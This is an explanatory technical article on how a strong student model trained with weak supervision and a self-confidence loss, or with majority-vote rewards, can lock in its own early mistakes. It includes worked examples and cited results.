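# Confirmation bias when a strong student model is trained on its own early mistakes

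## Strong students, weak labels and training on one's own answers

Researchers use weak-to-strong training to study how a less capable supervisor can train a more capable model. A small language model, the weak supervisor, labels a set of examples, and a larger pretrained model, the strong student, learns from those labels. Some of the labels are wrong, so to keep the student from copying them, researchers can add a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradict the supervisor. But the same term can make the student more certain of mistakes that the supervisor never made. Machine-learning researchers call it confirmation bias when a model grows more certain of wrong predictions because it trains on them.

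### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the setup at OpenAI as a stand-in for a harder problem, that of humans supervising models whose work they cannot reliably evaluate. The small model plays the part of the human. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the weak supervisor. Researchers finetune a small pretrained model (that is, train it further on one task) with correct labels, then collect its predictions on examples that it has not seen. Those predictions are the weak labels. The small model's own score is the weak performance.
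2. Train the strong student. Researchers finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels alone. Its score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train a ceiling model. Researchers finetune the same large model on correct labels, to see what it can do under good supervision. Its score is the strong ceiling performance.

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues turned 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions and split each one in half. The supervisor learned from the first half and labelled the second for the student. Its labels were probabilities, so 0.6 and 0.9 both meant "yes" but gave the student different targets. The student never trained on the correct answers (the ground truth). The experimenters used those answers to score it, and they consulted the scores while developing their methods, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Someone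 training a model on questions that no human can answer would not have such scores.

Burns and colleagues argue that a student can outperform its supervisor, even though it is trained only to imitate the supervisor's labels, because pretraining has already given the large model a good representation of most tasks. The weak labels need only indicate which task to perform. For example, a model that can write complicated code presumably also represents whether a piece of code follows the instructions given.

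The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the ceiling model 90% and the student 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. Comparisons between PGRs should take the size of the gap into account, because a small gap makes PGR sensitive to small changes in accuracy. With a supervisor at 85% and a ceiling at 90%, one point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.2.

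Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also used PGR. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days. When Anthropic tried the agents' best method on a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement, so even a very high PGR may hold only for the models and data used to measure it.

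Burns and colleagues list two ways in which their setup differs from the problem it is meant to model. Future models will probably have a ready representation of human behaviour, which would make a human supervisor easier to imitate than a small model is now. Today's students were also trained on a great deal of text by people who perform these tasks well, which may make good answers artificially easy to elicit. The student's own answers may therefore be better in the experiments than they would be on a task that no human has mastered, which matters a good deal for any method that relies on them.

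### Self-training and pseudo-labels

The old idea of training a model on its own answers comes from semi-supervised learning, where researchers have correct labels for only a few examples. *Self-Training*, a survey by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), describes the standard loop. A classifier learns from the labelled examples and then predicts labels for the unlabelled ones. Predictions whose confidence passes a threshold join the training set as if they were correct, and a new classifier learns from the enlarged set. The loop repeats until no unlabelled examples remain or no prediction passes the threshold.

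A label that enters training this way is a pseudo-label. The term became common after *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) applied the idea to deep networks, but *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) traces self-training back to at least 1995. Lee dropped the separate rounds and instead recomputed the target for each unlabelled example after every weight update, using the class the network currently rated most probable.

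The usual justification for training a model on its own answers is that examples of one class tend to form clusters, with sparse regions between them. Training on confident pseudo-labels pushes the boundary between classes out of the clusters and into the sparse regions, where it probably belongs. Lee showed that his method amounts to entropy regularization, which penalizes predictions that spread probability over several classes. The penalty falls as the predictions grow more confident, whether or not they are correct. If the clusters do not line up with the classes, or if the first classifier mislabels a cluster, the same training spreads the error.

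The confidence threshold offers only limited protection against wrong labels. A low threshold lets many of them in. Amini and colleagues point out that a very high threshold relies heavily on a confidence score that a small labelled sample may have biased.

A soft pseudo-label keeps the model's probability, so if a network gives 0.7 to "positive", the target is 0.7. A hardened pseudo-label rounds that probability to 0 or 1 by a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 the target becomes 1. The soft target matches the prediction and leaves nothing to correct, but the hardened one pushes the model to become more confident. Hardening also gives the same target to a near-guess at 0.52 and a firm answer at 0.98.

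Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998) defines the term in psychology as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. In a classic demonstration, Peter Wason's 1960 task, people guessing the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 mostly tested triplets that fitted their guess. Tarvainen and Valpola's *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) uses the term for a network that acts as its own teacher. The network's targets may be wrong, and if they carry too much weight, it stops learning anything new. The definition that best fits the present problem comes from a study of image classifiers, *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019), which defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network itself predicted. The network becomes more confident in its wrong predictions and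 tends to resist later changes. The analogy with people is loose, since the network uses its own output as evidence rather than choosing among pieces of evidence.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns and colleagues brought self-training into the weak-to-strong setup to deal with imitation. A student that trains only on weak labels may learn the supervisor's errors along with the task, above all where those errors are systematic and easy to learn. With unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The aim was for the student to learn what the supervisor intended without copying its mistakes, so they added a term that pulls the student towards its own current answer:

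$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = \alpha\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ \hat f_t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ f_w(x)\big)$$

For a yes-or-no task the symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is one training example, such as the text of a customer review.
- $f(x)$ is the student's current probability that the answer is "yes".
- $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, the supervisor's probability for the same answer.
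- $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's hardened prediction: 1 if $f(x)$ is above the threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise.
- $\alpha$ is the mixing weight, between 0 and 1. At 0 the student trains on weak labels alone.
- $\text{CE}$ is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. For a prediction $p$ and a target $y$ it equals $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p$ equals $y$.

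Cross-entropy is linear in the target, which means that two penalties for the same prediction collapse into one penalty against a blended target:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\cdot f_w(x) + \alpha\cdot \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

The two forms are equivalent, but the second is easier to reason about. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked with the same loss, describes the loss's effect as averaging the supervisor's soft labels with the student's hardened predictions. Suppose the weak label for a review is 0.3, leaning negative, and the student gives 0.7, leaning positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the student's hardened prediction is 1. If $\alpha$ is also 0.5, the target is half of 0.3 plus half of 1, or 0.65. This target keeps the student's answer positive, whereas training on the weak label alone would have pulled it down to 0.3 and reversed it.

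Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch of examples, rather than fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the student's predictions fell above it. They chose half because their datasets had about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers. EleutherAI used the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions. A student that gives 0.55 to a review may therefore get a hardened target of 0 if most of the other reviews in the batch score higher. This stops the student from drifting towards one answer for everything, but it also builds the researchers' assumption about class balance into the "own answer" in the loss. For datasets with uneven classes, Burns and colleagues advise using the weak labels to estimate what share of predictions should fall above the threshold.

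With this loss and a warm-up that raises $\alpha$ from zero, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80% where the gap between student and supervisor was widest. Later work has kept the formulation, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the three steps, the PGR formula and the loss in the same symbols.

The loss differs from ordinary self-training in ways that affect how far the older evidence applies. In semi-supervised learning, the model's own answers replace missing labels, and a small set of correct labels helps correct its mistakes. In the weak-to-strong setup, every example already has a label, the loss weighs the student's answer against it, and there may be no label that is certain to be correct. Burns and colleagues also note that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them harder to handle than labels flipped at random.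 However, a pretrained student begins with far better answers than the networks in most semi-supervised experiments, many of which start from random weights.

### Inherited errors and own errors

Suppose the task is to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, and one review reads "not bad at all". The small supervisor gives it a label of 0.3 because of the word "bad". If training on that label leads the student to call the review negative too, the student has an inherited error. The confidence loss is meant to prevent such errors, and the arithmetic above shows how it can.

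In another review, a customer praises the shop for a quick refund. The supervisor correctly gives it a weak label of 0.7. The student, early in its training, gives only 0.3, because the word "refund" came with complaints in most of the text it has read. This error is the student's own. It comes from the student's prior beliefs or its first training steps, not from the supervisor. The hardened prediction is 0, so with $\alpha$ at 0.5 the blended target is 0.35. Plain training on the weak label would have corrected the student by pulling it up to 0.7, but the confidence loss leaves it on the wrong side of the threshold.

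| Review | Correct answer | Weak label | Student | Blended target ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | Effect of the confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not bad at all" | Positive | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.65 | Protects a correct answer |
| Praise for a quick refund | Positive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.35 | Protects an own error |

The formula contains only the two predictions and the mixing weight $\alpha$, so it does not distinguish disagreements where the student is right from those where the supervisor is right. PGR does not separate the two kinds of error either. A student at 75% accuracy gets the same PGR whether its remaining mistakes came from the supervisor or from itself, although lowering $\alpha$ would tend to reduce the student's own errors and increase the inherited ones.

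A student's own errors do more harm early in training than late, because an early wrong prediction becomes part of a target, while nothing trains on a prediction made after the last update. The student may see the same review again, and in the meantime the update has changed parameters it uses for every other review. Its answers on similar refund stories therefore shift too, and the hardened versions of those answers become targets in turn. Amini and colleagues' survey describes this as a snowball effect. Burns and colleagues made only two passes over their language data, so in their runs the spread to similar examples probably matters more than repetition of any single one. Early predictions are also the least reliable, and hardening gives the least confident of them the same full-strength target as the most confident.

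In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) measured the effect of timing on a toy problem in which a small network learned to separate two interlocking half-moons of points over 200 training iterations. After about 25 iterations, further training did little to correct the wrong pseudo-labels. They then mixed in extra pseudo-labels from a clustering method for five epochs (passes over the data), starting either at the beginning of training or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Averaged over 20 runs, the extra labels helped more when they were added early.

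Part of that advantage may have arisen because the clustering labels were mostly better than the network's own labels in the initial stage, and there may have been less for them to fix later. The stall after 25 iterations is more informative, because wrong labels remained and training had almost stopped removing them. However, the network had as few as two correct labels per class to work from, so the figure of 25 iterations in 200 is weak evidence of how long the risky period lasts for a large pretrained student.

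## How a confidence term fixes an early mistake in place

In Wen and colleagues' toy network, wrong pseudo-labels persisted for most of the training run. Under the auxiliary confidence loss, some wrong answers can remain no matter how long training continues. The calculation below uses a single example to show why. It follows from the loss formula and does not come from a published paper.

### One example, followed to the end

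Suppose that the student can change its answer to one yes-or-no example without changing any other answer, and that the threshold for hardening is 1/2. Training adjusts the student's logit $z$, an unbounded number that the model converts into a probability of "yes" through $f = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a higher logit gives a higher probability.

Write $w$ for the weak label and $h$ for the student's hardened prediction, so that the blended target is $q = (1-\alpha)w + \alpha h$. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit is

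$$\frac{dL}{dz} = f - q$$

The hardened prediction counts as a constant here, because a small change in $f$ leaves it at 0 or 1. Gradient descent moves the logit against the slope, so in small steps the prediction rises when it is below the target, falls when it is above, and comes to rest when the two are equal. Each side of the threshold has its own target:

$$q = \begin{cases}(1-\alpha)w & \text{if the student leans to "no"}\\ (1-\alpha)w+\alpha & \text{if the student leans to "yes"}\end{cases}$$

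The target changes only if the prediction crosses 1/2. A student that leans toward "no" therefore keeps that answer permanently if $(1-\alpha)w$ is below 1/2. If $(1-\alpha)w$ is above 1/2, the student's prediction eventually crosses 1/2, the hardened prediction flips from 0 to 1, and the confidence term starts to push toward "yes".

Suppose the correct answer is "yes", the weak label gives it a probability of 0.8, and the student starts at 0.4. The supervisor is right, and the student is slightly wrong.

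| Mixing weight $\alpha$ | Target at the start | What happens | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | The student crosses 1/2 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | The student crosses 1/2 and the target jumps to 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | The student does not move | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | The student moves away from the correct answer | 0.2 |

The outcome flips at a mixing weight of 0.375, where 0.8 times $(1-\alpha)$ equals 1/2. Just below that weight, the student ends near 0.875, and just above it, the student ends slightly below 0.5. At weights between 0.375 and 0.5, the student becomes less sure of its wrong answer but never gives it up. It becomes more certain of the mistake, which is confirmation bias in the strict sense, only at weights above 0.5. The student's initial confidence doesn't affect where it ends, as long as it starts on the same side of 0.5. For example, with $\alpha$ at 0.5,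 a student that starts at 0.05 still ends at 0.4.

Even when the confidence term doesn't prevent a correction, it slows it. If each update changes the logit by $q-f$, the student in the example crosses 1/2 on the second update with $\alpha = 0$, on the third with $\alpha = 0.25$ and on the seventh with $\alpha = 0.35$. Burns and colleagues' students saw each language example only twice, so a correction that takes seven updates on the same example would also need updates on similar examples to finish.

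Now suppose that "no" is correct and all the numbers stay the same. The supervisor's weak label of 0.8 is now a confident mistake, and the student's 0.4 leans the right way. The student ends at 0.8 with $\alpha$ at 0, inheriting the supervisor's error, and at 0.2 with $\alpha$ at 0.75, which is correct. The predictions, targets and updates are identical in the two cases, so any mixing weight that preserves the student's correct prediction in the second case also preserves its mistake in the first.

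### Which weak labels can still overturn the student's answer

A student that starts on "no" stays there if $(1-\alpha)w < 1/2$, and a student that starts on "yes" stays there if $(1-\alpha)w+\alpha > 1/2$. Both conditions hold when

$$\frac{1-2\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)} < w < \frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

If the weak label falls inside this range, the student's final answer depends on which side of 1/2 the student starts on; otherwise, it matches the supervisor's answer. The range is centred on 1/2 and has width $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, which grows at an increasing rate as the mixing weight $\alpha$ rises.

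| Mixing weight $\alpha$ | Weak labels for which the starting side decides |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| 0.5 | Every label strictly between 0 and 1 |
| 0.75 | Every label, including 0 and 1 |

At a low mixing weight, the student keeps its own answer only where the supervisor is close to guessing. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, a weak label of 0.7 still overturns a wrong "no", but 0.6 does not. That may be a good trade, because a label of 0.6 carries little information. The trade is much worse at 0.5, where even a supervisor that is 99% sure can't overturn a wrong answer. At 0.75, even a weak label of exactly 1 moves a student that wrongly answers "no" only to 0.25.

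Burns and colleagues used a final mixing weight $\alpha$ of 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest. In this simplified picture, the weak label can no longer overturn the student's answer on an example at either weight. The timing of the confidence term therefore matters, because the supervisor can still correct the student on that example while $\alpha$ is low. It can also correct the student through its labels on other examples.

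### What the rest of the batch changes

A real student shares its parameters across examples, so training on similar reviews may raise a stuck prediction above 1/2 or push it further down, depending on whether the errors share a pattern.

The batch-median threshold that Burns and colleagues used can also let the student correct a stuck prediction. Suppose the student again predicts 0.4, the weak label is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If most other examples in the batch score below 0.4, the hardened prediction is 1, the target is 0.9, and the student moves towards the correct answer.

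Thresholding at the median also adds some errors that no student could avoid. If a batch of 32 contains 19 positive examples and 13 negative ones, only 16 predictions can be above the median, so at least three positive examples get a hardened prediction of 0 even if the student ranks every example correctly. Most batches are uneven, since a random batch of 32 from balanced data contains exactly 16 positives only about 14% of the time. These errors should do little lasting harm, because an example near the middle of the ranking gets 0 in one batch and 1 in another, depending on the other examples in the batch. An example that the student ranks near the bottom gets 0 almost every time, so the calculation with a fixed threshold is approximately right for it.

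Burns and colleagues found that balancing the batch this way made little or no difference for most of their datasets and model pairs, though it improved results significantly in a few settings. A fixed threshold is therefore a reasonable simplification for many tasks, but probably not for one where the student initially favours a single answer.

### Reversing the supervisor's part of the loss

The range of weak labels that can overturn the student also depends on how the loss penalizes disagreement with the supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, studied a version that swaps the roles of student and supervisor in that penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on the order in which they are compared. The usual direction penalizes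 the student for giving low probability to any answer to which the supervisor gives some probability. The reverse direction penalizes the student for giving probability to answers to which the supervisor gives little, so the student concentrates on the answers with the highest probability under the supervisor.

Yao and colleagues prove a guarantee for the reverse direction. Write $F^\star$ for the correct labelling, $F_w$ for the supervisor and $F_{sw}$ for the student trained on its labels. Then

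$$\text{KL}(F^\star, F_{sw}) \le \text{KL}(F^\star, F_w) - \text{KL}(F_{sw}, F_w)$$

Under the theorem, the student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount the two disagree. The proof assumes that the set of functions the student can learn is convex, as it is for certain models in which training changes only the last linear layer, and that one function in the set labels everything correctly. Early mistakes play no role in this result, because it describes the best solution and not the path to it. The theorem also leaves out the confidence term.

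They did combine the two in an experiment, using reverse cross-entropy for the supervisor's part and the usual confidence term for the rest. The one-example calculation extends to this loss. For a single yes-or-no example, reverse cross-entropy is $-f\log w-(1-f)\log(1-w)$, and its slope with respect to the logit is

$$-f(1-f)\,\log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The last factor grows without limit as the weak label approaches 0 or 1, so a very confident supervisor moves the student more than it can under the standard loss. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a weak label above about 0.88 overturns a wrong "no". Under the standard loss, even a label of 1 would only bring the student up to the threshold. At a weak label of 0.8, the student stays on the wrong side, and if it starts at 0.4 it drops to about 0.28, whereas under the standard loss it would stay at 0.4.

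By contrast, the factor $f(1-f)$ shrinks towards zero as the student becomes certain of either answer. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the weak label is 0.8, the standard loss pulls the logit up by 0.79 and the reversed loss by only 0.014. An early mistake that the student is confident in can therefore last a long time under reverse cross-entropy, even without a confidence term.

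The reversed loss should leave fewer of the student's own errors where the student is unsure and the supervisor is confident, and more where the student was nearly certain from the start. It should also copy more of the supervisor's confident mistakes. Yao and colleagues similarly warn that it may amplify extreme noise and biases in the weak labels. They trained GPT-2 models to judge which of two replies is less harmful, and found that the confidence term helped slightly and the reversed loss consistently beat the standard one. But they measured accuracy without separating the student's own errors from those it inherited from the supervisor, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.2 to limit instability from small batches. At that weight, the side the student starts on determines the outcome only for weak labels near 1/2, so their experiment provides little evidence about entrenchment at 0.5 or 0.75.

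### Majority-vote rewards

A similar process occurs when a language model trains without a supervisor on its own answers to open-ended questions, such as mathematics problems. The model generates several responses to a question, and a program extracts the final answer from each and finds the most common one. This majority answer serves as the hardened prediction. Responses that give it receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded responses more likely, and the model generates new ones.

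He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what one such update does. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check each answer.) The training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, here the model as it stood before the update. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. If training reached the best solution for a fixed reward, it would multiply the probability of every rewarded response by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescale all probabilities so that they sum to 1. A majority answer with probability $p$ would move to

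$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whatever that answer is. It divides the probability of every other answer, correct or not, by the same denominator.

Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the most likely answer is wrong and has probability 0.40, and the correct answer has probability 0.30. The remaining 0.30 is spread over many rare answers.

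| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The wrong answer starts only a third more likely than the correct one and ends about 27 times as likely. By then, a batch of 32 responses contains about one correct response on average, and nearly a third of batches contain none. Even if a perfect answer key replaced the majority vote at that point, those batches would have no correct response to reward.

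*SIMIT* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, includes a proof that when the initial majority is wrong and only the majority answer receives a positive reward, the update pushes the correct answer below its initial probability. *TRUER* (2026) illustrates this with a batch of 32 responses, of which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 have other wrong answers. Training uses group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method that scores each response against the others in its batch. Standard GRPO subtracts the batch's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each of the 18 wrong responses a score of about +0.88 and each of the 10 correct ones about −1.13. The update therefore reinforces the shared wrong answer and penalizes the correct one.

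When all 32 responses agree, they get the same reward and their scores are zero. *TRUER* notes that a batch with constant rewards gives no contrast to learn from. So once all the responses make the same mistake, they produce no updates, and the reward cannot correct it.

### When the majority answer takes over completely

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates carry the majority answer's probability to 1 under two assumptions:

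- **Majority stability.** The most frequent answer in every round is the one that was most frequent in the first.
- **Effective learning.** Every update raises the probability of that answer.

In the limit, the model gives only the initial majority answer, though it may still reach it through different chains of reasoning. Convergence is geometric, so the total probability of all other answers eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each update. For full updates, this factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37 when $\beta = 1$. In the example above, the total falls from 0.36 to 0.17 and then to 0.07, which is already close to that rate.

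Actual training moves only part of the way at each update. If every update covers at least a tenth of the distance to the full solution, the remaining probability eventually shrinks by about 6% each time. Training still reaches the same result, but there is more time to notice a problem. The second assumption, as plainly worded, is slightly too weak for the proof. A probability can rise at every step and still level off below 1 if the steps shrink fast enough, so the proof requires each update to cover at least a fixed share of the distance.

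The choice of reference model also matters. In the theorem, the reference moves along with training, so each update starts from the result of the last and the penalty never accumulates. If the penalty were always measured against the initial model instead, the same formula would give the majority answer an optimal probability of 0.64 in the example, and further training on the same majority would leave it there. The correct answer's probability would still fall from 0.30 to 0.18, but the answer would remain common enough to find.

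Majority stability is the more doubtful of the two assumptions. He and colleagues tested it by training on each of four mathematics problems separately, with 1,024 responses per round. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98%. They argue that even the 8 responses used in their ordinary runs give reasonable stability, but that depends on the size of the majority answer's lead. If the leading wrong answer has a probability of 0.40 and the correct answer 0.30, the correct answer gets more votes in about 29% of batches of 8 and ties in another 16%. A few early rounds like this could put the correct answer ahead, and the same updates would then reinforce it.

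*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes the process as a race between the leading answers, with a random outcome even when each step is small. *PowerFlow* (2026) avoids the stability assumption by replacing the sampled reward with its average over all possible batches. With the averaged reward, the model always converges to the answer that was most probable at the start, provided one answer leads outright and no answer starts with zero probability. The theorem explicitly excludes training on sampled rewards, which is what people do in practice.

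*SIMIT* proves that the answer that leads at the start keeps at least its initial advantage over each competitor until a round in which another answer ties or beats it. The probability of such a round depends on the number of responses and on how concentrated the answers are at the start, which gives a lower bound on the chance that the leader survives a given number of rounds. A wrong answer with a large early lead is therefore much more likely to become permanent than one with a narrow lead, and using few responses per round makes a narrow lead more likely to be lost.

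A majority-vote reward closely resembles the confidence loss when there are only two possible answers. *Co-RL* (2026) derives the average change in the probability of the correct answer under this reward and finds a turning point at one half. The probability tends to rise towards 1 if it starts above that point and fall towards 0 if it starts below. The confidence loss has the same endpoints when $\alpha$ is 1. When $\alpha$ is lower, the weak label keeps the final prediction away from complete certainty, and if $\alpha$ is low enough, the weak label can still pull the student across the threshold. A majority-vote reward has no weak label to counter the student's own answers.

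These results all treat each question separately. In a run on a set of mathematics problems, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that 13 of 66 majority answers that were initially wrong had become correct after 20 steps, which it attributes to training on the other problems. A wrong majority answer is therefore more likely to be corrected than the theorem alone suggests.

### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

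A majority vote can be wrong because the model favours a wrong answer, or because the responses in one batch happen to misrepresent what the model favours. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. Their analysis takes the model as it stands at one update, with an odd number $m$ of independent responses, and uses the following quantities:

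- $\rho$ is the probability that a single response is correct.
- $B$ is 1 if the answer that the model favours is wrong, meaning that $\rho$ is below 1/2, and 0 if it is right.
- $V$ is the probability that the vote in a batch differs from the answer that the model favours. This is the sampling noise.
- $U$ is the probability that the vote is wrong.

The relation between them is exact:

$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V$$

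If the model favours the correct answer, $B$ is 0 and the vote is wrong only through sampling noise, so $U$ equals $V$. If it favours the wrong answer, $B$ is 1 and the vote is right only when the sample is unrepresentative, so $U$ equals $1-V$.

A larger batch reduces the noise. Wang and colleagues apply a standard inequality to show that

$$V \le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

If each response is correct with probability 0.4, a single response is wrong 60% of the time. With 101 responses, the bound on $V$ is 0.13, so the vote is wrong at least about 87% of the time. The bound is loose, and the true figure is about 98%. With 501 responses, the vote is wrong more than 99.99% of the time. Generating more responses therefore gives cleaner labels on questions where the model is mostly right, but makes the wrong label nearly certain on the others.

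As the number of responses grows, the average vote error across a set of questions approaches the share of questions on which the model favours the wrong answer, as long as no question is too close to an even split. More responses do not reduce this share, and it remains in the bound that Wang and colleagues derive for the trained model's error, however many training questions there are. They conclude that a wrong underlying majority is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, because a decisive wrong majority looks just as reliable as a decisive right one. Their training method therefore targets only the effects of sampling noise, by making smaller updates on questions where the vote is close.

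These numbers assume that only two answers are possible. On an open-ended question, a correct answer with a probability of 0.4 may be the most common one if the wrong responses are scattered over many alternatives. The danger there is a single popular mistake, like the one at 0.40 in the earlier example, and a low rate of correct responses is not enough to establish that such a mistake exists.

The confidence loss differs from a majority vote because its hardened prediction has no sampling noise. With a fixed threshold, that prediction is always the answer the student currently favours, which is what a majority vote would return with unlimited responses. It therefore never picks the correct answer by chance while the student favours a wrong one, as a vote over a few responses can. To correct an early mistake, the student has to rely on the weak label, the other examples in its training data,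 or small chance variations in the threshold if it is set at the batch median.

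## Checking who is right when student and supervisor disagree

A mixing weight that protects the student's correct answers also protects its mistakes. Reinforcing the student therefore helps only if it is right more often than the supervisor where the two disagree. A researcher can measure this with a modest number of ground-truth labels before turning on the confidence term.

### Only disagreements change the score

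For example, a supervisor might label 1,000 yes-or-no examples and get 700 right. A student that copied all of the supervisor's labels would also get 700 right. Suppose two other students instead keep every answer they gave early in training. Student A is right on 600 of the 700 examples that the supervisor gets right and on 200 of the other 300. Student B is right on 480 of the 700 and 120 of the 300.

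| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 480 |
| Only the supervisor right | 100 | 220 |
| Only the student right | 200 | 120 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 180 |
| Student's score | 800 | 600 |
| Difference from copying the supervisor | +100 | −100 |

When there are only two possible answers and the student and supervisor are both right or both wrong, they have given the same answer, so keeping the student's changes nothing. Keeping Student A's answers loses 100 correct labels and avoids 200 wrong ones, while keeping Student B's loses 220 correct labels and avoids 120 wrong ones.

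If $d$ is the share of examples on which the two disagree, and $r$ is the share of those disagreements in which the student is right, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = d\,(2r-1)$$

Student A disagrees on 30% of examples and is right in two thirds of those cases. Student B disagrees on 34% and is right in only 35% of them. The break-even point is always one half. (With more than two possible answers, both can be wrong in different ways, which is a disagreement that leaves the score alone.)

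The change also equals the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's. This holds for any subset of examples, so the threshold for the student can differ with the supervisor's confidence. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that when a supervisor gave an answer 60% probability, that answer was right about 60% of the time. A student is worth reinforcing on such examples if it is right more than 60% of the time. Where the supervisor gives an answer 95% probability, the student would have to be right more than 95% of the time.

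The mixing weight determines which of these examples matter. In the one-example calculation with a weight of 0.25, the student keeps its early answer only where the weak label lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so those are the disagreements to count. With a weight of 0.5 or more, practically all the disagreements count.

Copying the supervisor is also an easy baseline to beat, since a student finetuned on weak labels alone usually outperforms its supervisor. Locking in Student A's early answers would add only 20 if plain finetuning took it to 780, and would lower the result by 20 if plain finetuning took it to 820.

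### The results of Burns and colleagues

The best-known evidence for the confidence loss is still from Burns and colleagues (2023), who found that it raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% on 22 language tasks. They got this result with the smallest supervisor and the largest student in a set of GPT-4-family models whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. With smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain finetuning. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets where the gap between the two models was small or where larger models scored worse even with correct labels.

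The researchers did not test why smaller students did worse, so these explanations are inferences. Based on the four-case count, a student not much better than its supervisor is probably right in fewer of their disagreements, so its own answers should be reinforced less. A smaller student may also copy more of the supervisor's errors, which the confidence term then reinforces. When the gap between student and supervisor is small, any loss also looks larger when expressed as PGR. Bad settings are a less likely cause, because the researchers tuned their methods only on the smaller models, using 8 of the datasets.

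Agreement measurements give more direct evidence of whether students copy their supervisor's errors. Agreement is the share of test examples on which the student and the supervisor give the same answer. A perfect student would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. After plain finetuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students must have copied some errors.

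Burns and colleagues then split the test examples by whether the supervisor was right. Write $s$ for the supervisor's accuracy, $a_R$ for agreement where it is right and $a_W$ for agreement where it is wrong. On a yes-or-no task,

$$\text{student accuracy} = s\,a_R + (1-s)(1-a_W)$$

The confidence loss significantly reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor, mainly by lowering $a_W$. In a few of the settings where the loss worked best, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the supervisor. This is good evidence that the loss works as intended.

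A fall in $a_R$ reflects the harm done by the confidence term. It measures how many more of the examples the supervisor got right the student gets wrong when trained with the term than with plain finetuning. This is the closest published measure of a student reinforcing its own errors. The paper plots $a_R$ against student size, but its text gives no figure for the fall and reports only that most of the lost agreement was on the supervisor's mistakes.

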